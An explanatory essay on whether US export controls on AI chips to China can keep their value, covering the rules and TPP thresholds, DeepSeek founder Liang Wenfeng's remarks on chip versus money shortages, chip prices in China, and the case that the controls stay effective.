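# Whether US export controls on AI chips can keep their value in the long competition with China

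## What the chip controls restrict and what it would mean for them to last

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China, and for most of that time officials' default has been to refuse one. These chip controls cover finished chips, such as Nvidia's H100. A companion set of equipment controls, to which Japan and the Netherlands have added their own, covers the machines a Chinese factory would need to make such chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the American rules.

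Chinese companies have kept releasing capable AI models despite the controls, and Washington has loosened some of its rules. Analysts therefore disagree about whether the controls can give the United States an advantage for many years, or whether they gave it one for a few years and are now losing their effect.

### What an AI chip does

An AI model is mainly a very long list of numbers, called parameters. To produce text, a computer turns the words so far into numbers, multiplies them by the parameters and adds up the results, which takes many billions of calculations for every word or part of a word. An ordinary processor does a few of these calculations at a time, while an AI chip has thousands of arithmetic units working side by side. One such chip, the H100, can carry out about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers (those stored in sixteen binary digits). People in the field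 call the computing power used to train and run models "compute".

Training takes the most computation. The computer predicts the next piece of a text, measures how wrong the prediction was, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error, then repeats this for trillions more pieces. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each piece of text, compared with two when the finished model runs.

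A rough calculation shows why training an advanced model takes tens of thousands of chips. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the European Union's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and that some researchers want to raise that threshold to 10^26. At the higher figure, a single H100 would need about 8,000 years, assuming it runs at 40% of its rated speed because chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data. To finish in ninety days, a laboratory would need about 32,000 H100s, with fast connections between them because the chips must keep exchanging their corrections to the parameters. The requirement is also growing, since the compute used in the largest training runs doubles about every six months, according to Ansari.

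Running a model strains a different part of the hardware, the connection to memory. The chip has to fetch the parameters from memory repeatedly as it generates text, and it can easily sit idle while they arrive. Manufacturers therefore place stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right beside the processor, and without HBM an AI chip runs far below its rated speed. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters, the active parameters, for each piece of text, which reduces the arithmetic, but all the parameters must still be stored. A handful of chips can serve one user, but a company with tens of millions of users needs a great many, in the same months that its researchers want chips for the next training run.

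### The firms that the supply depends on

Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips. At the end of 2025, it accounted for 67% of global AI computing capacity, Google for 18% and Amazon for 11%, according to Stanford University figures in *Beyond Chips*, a review of the controls by the American Action Forum, a policy institute. The Chinese company Huawei had a small but growing share.

Nvidia has no factories of its own, so Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes its processors, as it does for Google and Amazon. TSMC in turn depends on ASML, a Dutch company that is the only maker of EUV lithography machines. These machines print chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and nobody makes the most advanced chips economically without them. ASML is not allowed to sell them to China. Nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from three companies, SK Hynix and Samsung in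 South Korea and Micron in the United States. Chipmaking machinery as a whole is almost as concentrated. The United States, Europe and Japan create 89% of the value in that market, according to industry figures that the American Action Forum cites.

Governments that want to slow an AI programme restrict chips because compute is easier to control than algorithms, which spread through papers and in people's heads. Ansari summarises the argument that compute is detectable, because big training runs need buildings full of hardware and a lot of electricity; quantifiable, because it can be measured in operations; and excludable, meaning that a seller can keep a buyer from getting it. Compute is excludable only while there are few sellers and they cooperate. Washington secures some of that cooperation by law, since its rules also cover certain chips that foreign factories make with American technology,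 so TSMC cannot simply fill an order that Nvidia has to decline.

### The rules in order

BIS and the White House have changed the rules roughly once a year, and in both directions.

- October 2022: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) imposed a licence requirement on sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and, in a separate part, of machines for making advanced chips.
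- October 2023: with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule of nearly the same name, officials widened the technical test to catch weaker chips and extended the licence requirement to Chinese companies' sites abroad.
- January 2025: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* extended the licence requirement to the whole world, but the Trump administration announced that May, days before the rule was due to take effect, that it would not enforce it.
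- April 2025: Washington told Nvidia that it needed a licence to ship the H20, a weaker chip that the company had developed for the Chinese market, as AFP recounts.
- December 2025: President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into effect on 15 January.
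- November 2026: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) brought in licences for chips bound for foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, a way round the controls that officials call remote access.

Although the January 2025 rule went unenforced, the 2023 requirement for Chinese companies abroad stayed in force throughout, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains. Because that requirement applied to the buyer, a Chinese company needed a licence to buy restricted chips for use in Singapore, but a Singaporean company could buy them freely and rent them to the Chinese one. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* describes how data centres multiplied under this arrangement until November 2026.

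### How the rules measure a chip

To decide which chips need a licence, BIS uses a figure that it calls total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of each operation

For an H100 working on 16-bit numbers, TPP is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. Multiplying by bit length lets officials compare chips that work at different precision. An H100 can do about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which are half as long, so its TPP stays about the same. The news site The Vanguard USA (2026) reports a calculation that 12 million TPP, the trigger in the November 2026 rule, equals the power of about 750 H100s. That works out to 16,000 each, close to the 15,800 calculated here.

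In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the main threshold at a TPP of 4,800. An H100 has more than three times that. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 also falls under the strictest category if its "performance density", which is TPP divided by the area of the chip, reaches 5.92. Without this test, a designer could split one powerful chip into several small ones and sell them as a set. The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it both calculated fast and exchanged data fast with other chips, so Nvidia slowed the connections, left the calculating speed almost unchanged and sold the result in China as the H800. The 2023 rule dropped the connection test. Nvidia then built the H20, with a TPP of about 2,370, just under a second threshold of 2,400 that BIS had set for less powerful chips.

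TPP does not measure memory, which also affects what a chip can do. The H20 has about 15% of an H100's arithmetic performance but faster memory, so it is poor for training large models but rather good for running them. When the Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed its rules for the H200, it set limits on both, requiring a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The new TPP ceiling is more than four times the 2023 threshold. Chips between those two TPP figures still need a licence, but officials now review applications for China case by case instead of presuming refusal.

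A threshold for single chips also doesn't limit how many a buyer collects. Analysts compare countries' total computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same amount. Measured by TPP, seven H20s make slightly more than one H100-equivalent. In practice, seven weak chips do less in training than one strong chip because they use more power and spend more time passing data between them, so these totals tend to overstate the capacity of whoever owns the weaker hardware.

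### What officials said the controls were for

The first rule had military aims. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions and logistics, improve autonomous systems for radar and electronic warfare, and refine calculations for nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also cited China's surveillance of its citizens. In BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), Alan Estevez, then the head of the bureau, described his goal as keeping sensitive technology with military uses from China's military, intelligence and security services. Yet the licence requirement applied to every buyer in China, including firms that sell nothing to the military. In the part of the rule on chipmaking, BIS argued that "military-civil fusion", China's policy of joining civilian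 and defence research, made it hard to tell where an item would end up.

These early texts treated economic concerns mainly as a reason to limit the controls. In 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it had also tried not to undercut American technology leadership or interfere unduly with trade, and it noted that the 2018 export control law treats such leadership as a matter of national security.

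By January 2026 leadership had moved to the front. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the H200 opening by the need to maintain American "technological superiority", and it attached conditions meant to protect the supply of chips to American customers and to ensure that China's advanced computing did not exceed that of the United States. This is a much lower bar than the one in 2022. A China with nine-tenths of America's computing power would clear it. Ten months later the language hardened again: the Bureau of Industry and Security now wanted to undermine the ability of Chinese companies to train advanced models on American chips abroad, and named weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the dangers. The accompanying press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026),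 paired this with a commercial aim, the worldwide adoption of American technology. ("Super intelligence" is the current administration's official term for AI in general.)

These aims require different levels of control. A weapons laboratory may need far fewer chips than a company that trains a leading model and serves it to the public. If a few per cent of the restricted chips get past the controls, that may be enough for the laboratory but not for the company.

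### How a control loses its value, and what lasting would mean

A control is durable here if it still gives the United States an advantage worth its cost years after officials imposed it. American firms pay for compliance and may lose foreign market share, as the American Action Forum points out. The United States can lose the advantage in four ways.

China can learn to make the restricted goods itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security anticipated this in 2022, when it wrote that the ability to produce advanced chips inside China would itself be contrary to American interests. It therefore controls chipmaking equipment too, with a presumption that licences will be refused for Chinese-owned factories making processors at the "14 or 16 nanometre" generation or newer. Ansari thinks the period in which chipmaking is concentrated enough for governments to exploit is already narrowing.

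China can also obtain restricted chips without making them. Smugglers route servers through third countries, companies buy through affiliates and intermediaries, and a laboratory in Beijing can rent chips located in Malaysia. These chips are still fully useful, so the controls lose value in proportion to how many China can use.

The government can also give up a control by repealing it, granting licences freely or not enforcing it. Recent examples, from the last two years, are the H200 licences and the worldwide rule that never took effect. Allied governments can do the same with their own equipment controls. A later administration can restore a rule, but it cannot recall the chips already exported, which keep working for years.

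Finally, the restricted chips can become less important. If engineers learn to train an equally good model with a tenth of the chips, or if progress comes to depend on something other than compute, a chip shortage hurts less even if the controls stay just as tight. The American Action Forum takes the capable models of the Chinese company DeepSeek as a sign that adaptation can offset limits on compute. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because American laboratories can also use better methods, and on more chips.

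The controls can count as a success even if China keeps advancing. The American Action Forum compares them with the Cold War committee through which the United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc. The committee's controls delayed the bloc's acquisition of technology but did not prevent it. The forum concludes that chip controls can at most be expected to slow China down.

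A rough calculation shows how much a shortage of chips might delay China. Suppose that the largest American training run uses k times the compute of the largest Chinese one, that the compute of both doubles every six months, and that both sides know the same methods. Then the time a Chinese model takes to match an American one is six months multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of k. A four-to-one American advantage gives a delay of one year, ten to one gives twenty months, and sixty-four to one gives three years. The assumptions are crude, and methods in particular are never equal, but because the delay grows only with the logarithm of the advantage, China can be desperately short of chips and still be only a year or so behind.

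## What DeepSeek's founder says about money and chips, and how far the figures agree

The controls hold China back more if its laboratories have money for chips they cannot buy. If the laboratories could not afford many more chips anyway, the controls explain less of their lag, and lifting them would change less. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023 and still runs it, has spoken about this twice, to a Chinese business magazine in 2024 and to his investors in 2026, and what he said differed somewhat.

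### The 2024 interview

The interview appeared in July 2024 in Waves, an offshoot of the Chinese business site 36Kr. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* is an annotated English translation. The interviewer had seen reports that High-Flyer, the hedge fund that paid for DeepSeek, wanted to spin off the company and list it on a stock exchange, and asked whether Liang planned to raise money. Liang said he had no such plans in the short term. "Money has never been the problem for us," he said; "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem."

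DeepSeek's founder said the famous sentence to explain why the company wanted no investors, and as a statement about DeepSeek in 2024 it is easy to believe. High-Flyer was one of China's four largest computer-driven hedge funds. 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023) recounts that it put about 200 million yuan into a first AI cluster of 1,100 chips and 1 billion yuan into a second one two years later. It then had around 10,000 of Nvidia's A100s, the generation before the H100, at a time when no more than five companies in China had so many. The fund could find a billion yuan by itself. But after October 2023 it couldn't order newer Nvidia chips of comparable power, because by then the rules covered even the slowed-down H800.

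Liang also estimated that Chinese laboratories needed four times as much computing power as American ones for the same result. He attributed one doubling to their model designs and training methods, and another to their less efficient use of data. By that estimate, a shortage of chips held back a Chinese company more than the same shortage would have held back an American one.

He also saw problems other than chips. Asked why Chinese companies copied instead of inventing, he pointed to the profits of ByteDance and Tencent and said that the country certainly had enough capital but lacked confidence and the knowledge of how to organise talented people. That answer is a reason to trust his statement about the bans, because someone looking for an excuse would be unlikely to volunteer that his own industry was timid and badly organised. He did still have motives for what he said, since a foreign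 ban is a convenient explanation for being behind, and a founder who wants to keep outside shareholders away will naturally say that he doesn't need their money.

### The leaked transcript

Less than two years later, DeepSeek was seeking investment. The amount under discussion in April 2026 was at least 300 million dollars, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. The round that closed at the end of May raised more than 50 billion yuan, or about 7.4 billion dollars. Liang met the investors online for about four hours on 20 May, and a purported transcript of the meeting circulated on the Chinese internet in late July.

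Neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed it. Gelonghui, a Chinese financial site, hosts the full Chinese text with a warning that it is unconfirmed. Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, gives the same warning about the minutes that the business outlet Yicai saw.

The meeting itself almost certainly took place. Five weeks before the leak, *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) cited a source who described an online meeting in May at which Liang repeatedly told investors that he was pursuing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches human abilities. Also in June, the news site ChainCatcher printed quotations from a four-hour meeting. One is a rather odd argument that if AI came to make up 20% of GDP, a company that wanted 5% would lose to one that wanted 1%, which would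 lose to one that wanted 0.1%. The leaked text contains the same argument with the same percentages. A forger could have copied it from ChainCatcher, but would then have had to invent hours of rambling talk around it, including dropped calls.

Later events also suggest that the leaked transcript is genuine. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang was reportedly so furious about the leak that he paused the next funding round, and people seldom react like that to a fake. Tencent Tech, a news service belonging to the largest outside investor in the round, also published an edited version of the talk. Wu's English translation in *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng’s Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point* is based on that version.

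The exact wording is much less reliable. Speech-recognition software evidently produced the text, and it garbles names. An investor asks about catching up with "MILES" and reaching the "Office" level, very probably meaning Anthropic's models Mythos and Opus. The Low Down, a newsletter from the consultancy Momentum Works, kept the garbled words in its English version and explained MILES as DeepSeek's own training software. Where Liang says that DeepSeek cannot afford to train the largest models, the text has the Chinese character for "call" instead of the one for "train".

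Within a few sentences, Liang puts DeepSeek's lag behind the United States at 12 months, 12 to 18 months, 6 to 12 months, and two years. The sums of money also differ between translations. An English version on 36Kr made an error converting from the Chinese unit of a hundred million, so every sum is ten times too large and the funding round appears as 500 billion yuan instead of 50 billion. Sinocism (2026), which prints the Chinese and English side by side, has the correct amounts: 20 billion yuan from Liang himself, 10 billion from Tencent, 5 billion from the battery maker CATL, and smaller shares from others.

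The transcript is therefore good evidence of what Liang argued, and reasonable evidence for figures that he repeated or that agree with other figures. It is poor evidence for any claim that depends on a single word.

### Short of chips and short of money

According to the transcript, Liang said DeepSeek would buy every chip it could get at a reasonable price, and would pay something of a premium. Cash in the bank earned about 2% a year, he said, while a server earned back its cost in ten months at the prices DeepSeek charged its customers. He would be delighted to turn all the new money into chips within six months, but he didn't expect to, because chips were scarce and expensive. He said the company's buyers would have done an outstanding job if they managed to spend 20 billion yuan that year.

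That is two-fifths of the round, and the most direct evidence in the transcript that chips were a tighter limit than money in the spring of 2026.

DeepSeek had about 20,000 "H equivalents" at the time, which presumably means chips of the H100's class. Most had arrived in the previous month or two, so the company had fewer than 10,000 at the start of 2026. Large further deliveries were due, nearly all of them from Nvidia. These figures are hard to reconcile with the analyst Dylan Patel's guess, reported by ChinaTalk in late 2024, that DeepSeek had access to more than 50,000 chips of the H100's generation. Part of the difference may come from how the chips were counted, since that generation includes the much weaker H20, and 50,000 H20s would amount to only about 7,500 H100-equivalents. Patel may also have included High-Flyer's own machines or rented ones, or may have guessed too high.

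Liang said China was short of computing power partly because its companies could not buy the chips and partly because they invested much less than their American competitors. He said the largest models had about 800 billion active parameters, while China's best had tens of billions. Training a model of the largest size would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's newest, not counting any used for research. DeepSeek could not afford that, he said, even if it spent all 50 billion yuan. Zhang's account from the minutes agrees on this point.

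The 800 billion is Liang's estimate, since American laboratories do not publish the figure. It counts only active parameters, so it is not directly comparable with the sizes in news reports about DeepSeek's own models. For example, the 1.6 trillion parameters that The Decoder's *DeepSeek needs more cash* gives for the largest version of V4 is the total.

Liang's figures for chips and model sizes are at least consistent with each other. On 16-bit numbers, a chip of the GB300's generation does roughly the work of two and a half H100s, so 50,000 of them equal about 125,000 H100s. Running for ninety days at 40% of their rated speed, they would perform about 4 × 10^26 operations. At six operations per active parameter per token, that is enough to train a model with 800 billion active parameters on 80 trillion tokens, a large but believable amount of text. DeepSeek's 20,000 chips, used in the same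 way on the same text, could train a model of about 130 billion active parameters if they did nothing else for three months. Liang told the investors that DeepSeek was working at about 50 billion and might begin training a model of about 150 billion at the end of the year. He also said that he bases the size of a model on the chips he has, not on what size he thinks is enough.

Taken together, Liang's remarks suggest that he regards the chip shortage as a delay rather than a barrier. Earlier in the meeting he said that money was certainly not a problem and that resources were not a problem either. He was discussing what could stop DeepSeek from reaching its goal at all, and his answer was the loss of its staff. Anything else, he said, would at most delay the company, perhaps by a year. This is compatible with his later remark that resources were the biggest gap with the United States, because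 he was then comparing the two countries' present positions.

But he went too far when he attributed every difference between the two countries to computing power, even the difference in talent. When asked about data, he named other limits himself. Companies pay experts to write and check training examples, which costs as much in China as in America. Liang first said that DeepSeek had too little capital to buy much of this data. Asked again, he said that the real limit was time, because Chinese companies had begun in earnest only half a year before, and that neither more money nor more chips would speed things up much. The Low Down includes both answers in its selection but does not comment on the difference.

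### What Liang wanted from his investors

In 2026 Liang was speaking to investors who were about to put in several billion dollars on unusual terms. Most had to invest through a partnership that he controlled, with no votes and no way out for five years. Investors in that position want to hear that their money will help. Liang's claim that all the gaps come down to computing power suits that purpose, because money can fix a shortage of computing power but not a lack of ideas. His claim that even 50 billion yuan would not pay for a model of the largest size also prepared them for a second request, which came within weeks. The Decoder reported that in July DeepSeek was already in talks about another round, to build data centres and buy chips.

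His admission that he could not spend the money works against that interest, because it told the investors that most of their money would sit in a bank at 2% for the time being. He had 20 billion yuan of his own invested alongside theirs, and nothing obvious to gain from understating what his buyers could achieve. The size of the stock is also fairly credible, because the host asked everyone not to pass on figures and specifically mentioned the number of chips. Liang also said in passing that DeepSeek could obtain "noncompliant" chips, a claim he would be unlikely to invent in front of strangers when American officials might be listening.

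The founder's evidence is stronger on the shortage of chips than on the shortage of money, which needs a separate check against prices.

### Two limits on what a company can buy

A buyer of chips faces two limits, which a one-line model can express:

chips bought = the smaller of (budget ÷ price) and (quantity on offer)

A larger budget buys more chips only if the first number is smaller, because money is then the limit. If the second is smaller, the limit is the supply of chips, and extra money can't buy more.

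Liang's figures for DeepSeek in 2026 show, even without knowing the price of chips, that their supply limited the company more than money did. He had a budget of 50 billion yuan and hoped to spend at most 20 billion. The number of chips on offer would have had to rise to two and a half times its level before the money ran out.

In an April 2026 Reuters report, published by The Standard as *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, industry sources put the price of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips at about 7 million yuan (1 million dollars) in China, against 550,000 dollars in the United States. At the Chinese price of 875,000 yuan a chip, the whole round would have bought about 57,000 B300s, and the 20 billion yuan that Liang thought could be spent would have bought about 23,000. Even the smaller purchase would have more than doubled DeepSeek's stock of chips within a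 year, so the company could be short of chips and still be growing fast.

The same prices can be used to test his claim about the largest models. The B300 is the processor inside the GB300 system. The full system costs more because it comes in large racks with additional processors and connections, so the results are on the low side. The test assumes that buildings, power supply and networks cost half as much as the chips do at American prices, and that a laboratory needs the same amount of equipment again for research. Both assumptions are crude, though Liang himself insisted that a laboratory must do a great deal of research before it can responsibly train a very large model.

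| Cost of 50,000 chips for one training run, in billions of yuan | At the Chinese price | At the American price |
|---|---|---|
| Chips alone | 44 | 23 |
| With buildings, power and networks | 55 | 35 |
| With as much again for research | 111 | 70 |

Liang was right that 50 billion yuan would not be enough, but only narrowly, and for a reason he did not give. The chips alone would have used up nearly all of it at Chinese prices, whereas at American prices it would have paid for the whole training facility and left 15 billion yuan over. Adding the research makes the total too large for DeepSeek at either price. So the lack of money he described is real at the scale of the American leaders, but a good part of it comes from scarcity driving up the price of chips in China.

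DeepSeek raised the target for its second funding round from 50 billion yuan to 80 billion and then to about 100 billion, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*. The final amount was 105.5 billion yuan, or 15.8 billion dollars, according to Asianet Newsable's *Alice Huang-Linked Firms Reportedly Used DeepSeek Funding Round*, which draws on reporting by The Information. The two rounds together come to about 155 billion yuan. On the figures in the table, that would more than cover both the training facility and the research at Chinese prices.

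But it would take 100,000 chips, more than four times as many as Liang had hoped in May to buy in a year. The October round gave DeepSeek a larger budget, but unless supply has improved a great deal since May, the company is still limited by how many chips it can get.

Liang may have had several reasons to raise another 100 billion yuan when he could not spend 50 billion in May. Some of the money can go on things that no export rule covers. DeepSeek is building a large data centre at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round*, and computing power was the central aim of the round. He may also have expected supplies to improve, from Huawei or elsewhere. And a company preparing to list its shares has good reason to take money while investors are offering it. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising*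 (2026) reports that DeepSeek may go public in 2027 and that Liang still owns 67.4% of it, so he gave up fairly little in exchange.

Money does limit DeepSeek if the comparison is with a whole American company rather than one training run. Anthropic raised 65 billion dollars in one month in the spring of 2026 and OpenAI raised 122 billion in March, according to Outlook Business' *China’s AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round*. DeepSeek's two rounds come to about 23 billion dollars. Even if there had been no export rules and it had paid American prices, DeepSeek could not have bought as much as either company could.

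### How each shortage makes the other worse

In practice the controls affect budget, price and quantity, though the model treats them as separate. This makes it hard to say what share of China's disadvantage comes from a lack of money.

At the April prices, a Chinese buyer paid about 1.8 times as much as an American one for the same server, so each yuan bought 55% of the computing power it would have bought in the United States. The premium works like a tax on Chinese AI spending, except that the money goes to smugglers and middlemen. Its effect on the lag is modest, because with compute doubling every six months, a Chinese laboratory with the same budget as an American one will be about five months behind.

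The controls also reduce budgets. An analyst at the consultancy Ankura China Advisors told Reuters, in remarks relayed by Outlook Business, that DeepSeek and similar firms cannot buy the best American chips and so have no reason to match American computing budgets. Some Chinese firms have therefore spent less because they could not buy the best chips, not because they were short of money. Access to chips can also be part of the case for investing. In the October round, according to Asianet Newsable, DeepSeek's representatives presented certain companies to prospective investors as a source of restricted Nvidia chips.

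If a server earns back its price in ten months, as Liang says, each server that DeepSeek fails to get this year might also leave it with less money next year. That effect would be weaker at the rents The Standard reports. It says Chinese companies rent such machines for up to 190,000 yuan a month, and at that rent a server costing 7 million yuan needs about three years to pay for itself. Liang's ten months depends on DeepSeek's unusually efficient software, on what it actually paid, and on having customers for every machine, which he himself doubted. He told the investors that demand, not computing power, would eventually limit sales to businesses, and that a lower price would hardly increase use. As he describes it, the chip shortage hurts research and training first, and the business of selling access to finished models much less.

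Money can also ease the limit on quantity a little. A buyer who offers more will get chips that would otherwise have gone to another buyer or stayed outside China. This works well for one company, and Liang's willingness to pay a premium shows that he knew it. It helps China as a whole only to the extent that higher prices bring more chips into the country, rather than just raising what Chinese companies pay for the same chips.

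### Other Chinese companies

DeepSeek is unusual in having a rich founder and, for most of its life, few customers. China's large internet companies are a better test of whether the country is short of money or of chips, because they have had large profits and a pressing commercial need for computing power.

China's big technology companies spend far less than their American counterparts. In February 2025 Alibaba promised at least 380 billion yuan, about 53 billion dollars, for cloud computing and AI over three years. Alphabet, Google's parent, had capital spending of about 91 billion dollars in 2025 alone, and in February 2026 it forecast 175 to 185 billion for that year. The Financial Times reported at the end of 2025 that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, planned to spend about 160 billion yuan, or 23 billion dollars, in 2026. That was only slightly more than it had spent the year before,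 and about an eighth of Alphabet's forecast. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, quoted in The Chatter's *Global Chatter*, put capital spending for the whole industry at 1 trillion dollars in May 2026 and expected it to reach three or four times that. Huang sells the chips and has every reason to exaggerate the figure, but no plausible correction would bring the Chinese totals near the American ones.

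These figures are an imprecise measure of computing power. Capital spending also includes warehouses and offices. A Chinese company that rents machines abroad will usually book the rent as a running cost, so its capital spending understates the computing power it uses. Spending on smuggled chips overstates computing power, because each yuan buys less than the books suggest.

Tencent's case helps to separate a shortage of chips from a shortage of money. In November 2025 it told analysts that its capital spending for the year would be below its earlier guidance because of the supply of AI chips, although it had the money to spend. This is the same complaint as Liang's, but Tencent is a much larger company and made it publicly, to shareholders who could check it against the accounts. Alibaba's behaviour is also hard to explain by a lack of funds. Bloomberg's *Alibaba, Tencent Investors Look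 Past Slow Growth to AI Potential* (2026) reports that Alibaba recorded its first operating loss since 2021, partly because of its AI spending, and that its chief executive, Eddie Wu, indicated it would probably spend "far, far" more than it had planned.

Prices are better evidence than budgets of whether Chinese buyers lack money or chips. If they were short of money and had plenty of chips to choose from, sellers could not charge more in China than in the United States. In late 2025 a B300 server cost about 4 million yuan in China and about $500,000 in America, a premium of roughly 14%. By April 2026 the premium had risen to about 80%. The Standard's sources attributed the rise to strong demand and an American crackdown on smuggling, which had cut off much of the supply. Chinese companies evidently had the money to pay more when the chips became scarcer.

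The low premium of late 2025 does not prove that chips were plentiful then, because the price leaves out the drawbacks of buying restricted hardware. Nvidia does not service such machines, and many Chinese technology companies avoid keeping them on their own books for fear of American sanctions. A cautious company could have found a B300 at a small premium and still decided not to buy it, and its shortage of chips would then not have shown up in the price.

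Washington was only partly responsible for the chip scarcity of April 2026. Both governments had by then approved exports of the H200, but none had reached China because they disagreed about the conditions of sale. This dispute caused some of the premium on the B300, so settling it would have lowered the premium without any change in the American limits on chips.

Liang named one more cause, unrelated to export rules. He told the investors that the United States had perhaps three companies building leading models, while China had far too many, each doing much the same work with a small share of the country's chips and capital. He expected three or four to survive. If eight Chinese laboratories of equal size merged into four, each would have twice the chips for its largest training run, without China buying or making any more. That doubling equals about six months of growth in training compute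 at the recent pace.

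## The case that the controls can stay effective for years

People who expect the controls to last assume that American companies will get more chips every year while China stays short of them, not that China will run out of money. Dario Amodei made this case in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025, days after DeepSeek's R1 model caused Nvidia's share price to fall about 17%. He runs Anthropic, an American AI company that gains commercially if its Chinese rivals are short of chips. Gregory Allen (2025), in *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, put a similar case to a Senate subcommittee that December. He advises the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and used to direct strategy at the Pentagon's AI centre. In *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, Sam Bresnick (2026), a research fellow at Georgetown University,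 argued in June 2026 against Washington's loosening of the rules.

### The argument in steps

None of the three sets out the whole argument as a list. Put together from their texts, it runs roughly like this:

1. A model's abilities grow with the compute that goes into it. In Amodei's words, "scaling up the training of AI systems leads to smoothly better results".
2. Laboratories do not pocket what they save through better methods. The savings, Amodei writes, "end up entirely devoted to training smarter models".
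3. Computing power is where the United States is furthest ahead. Allen calls it "the largest single advantage that the United States enjoys over China".
4. China cannot soon make up the difference itself. Its own chips, Amodei writes, "won't be able to compete with US-made chips any time soon".
5. China cannot smuggle enough chips either, if officials enforce the rules. "$1B of economic activity can be hidden," according to Amodei, "but it's hard to hide $100B".
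6. China will build its own chip industry whatever Washington does. Strict controls, Bresnick writes, "will do little to further China's ambitious self-sufficiency aims".

Amodei calls well-enforced controls "the only thing that can prevent China from getting millions of chips", and on this view they keep their value as long as governments enforce them.

The last clause of the conclusion goes a little further than any of the three supporters do. Amodei expected an American lead "at least temporarily", and thought that AI systems able to improve their successors might make it permanent. Bresnick calls the controls porous and a "delaying tactic". Another supporter, David Feith, who handled technology policy at the National Security Council, told the Senate in *AI and the American Dream* (2026) that the advantage "will last only if U.S. and allied policy preserves it". So the claim is conditional,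 and it could be true even if Chinese laboratories matched every American model a year or two late.

### Why cheaper training does not close the gap by itself

Amodei illustrates the link between compute and ability with invented but plausible numbers. A model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. Each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points. A better method lowers the cost of every result, so 40% might cost $5 million instead of $10 million. He guesses that such improvements cut the cost of a given result to about a quarter each year.

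It is tempting to conclude that chips matter less each year. The conclusion doesn't follow if both countries use the better methods:

effective compute = operations performed × efficiency of the methods

Suppose an American laboratory has ten units of compute and a Chinese laboratory has one. A new method doubles the efficiency of both, giving them the equivalent of twenty units and two units. The Chinese laboratory can now train a model it couldn't train before, but the American laboratory still has ten times as much compute.

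*2028* (2026), a policy paper from Amodei's company, Anthropic, adds that a company with more compute should also improve its methods faster, because finding better methods takes experiments and experiments take chips. DeepSeek is an awkward case for this claim because it used fewer chips to find techniques that were new to American companies, which began copying them after DeepSeek published them.

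The invented numbers also have a limit that Amodei does not discuss. After two more tenfold increases, the American model solves every task on the list, and the Chinese model does the same one step later. The difference in compute then remains but gives no advantage on those tasks. The first two premises therefore imply a lasting advantage only if there are always harder tasks worth paying for.

### A fixed threshold and a moving frontier

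The figure of 4,800 TPP has been in the American rules since 2022. The best chip of that year, the H100, had 3.3 times that figure. The best chip of 2025, Nvidia's B300, reaches about 56,000, nearly twelve times the figure. The limit became far stricter relative to the best chips on sale even though the number didn't change.

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and two colleagues at MIT, 2026) measures how fast those chips improve. The researchers collected the specifications of 102 Nvidia data-centre chips, from the first models of the mid-2000s to the B300, and fitted a constant growth rate to each property.

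| Property | Years to double |
|---|---|
| Calculating speed, 16-bit numbers | 1.43 |
| Calculating speed, 32-bit numbers | 1.67 |
| Calculating speed, 64-bit numbers | 2.05 to 3.79 |
| Memory size and bandwidth | 3.29 to 3.41 |
| Price at release | 5.03 |
| Power consumption | about 15 |

These are the manufacturer's theoretical maximums, which chips rarely reach in use. They are still a consistent measure over time, and with a fixed threshold they imply:

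gap after t years = gap at the start × 2^(t ÷ 1.43)

Over five years, the gap in calculating speed grows by a factor of about eleven, while memory improves by a factor of only about three. An exportable chip with good memory, such as the H20, should therefore stay useful for running models long after it is no longer practical for training the largest ones.

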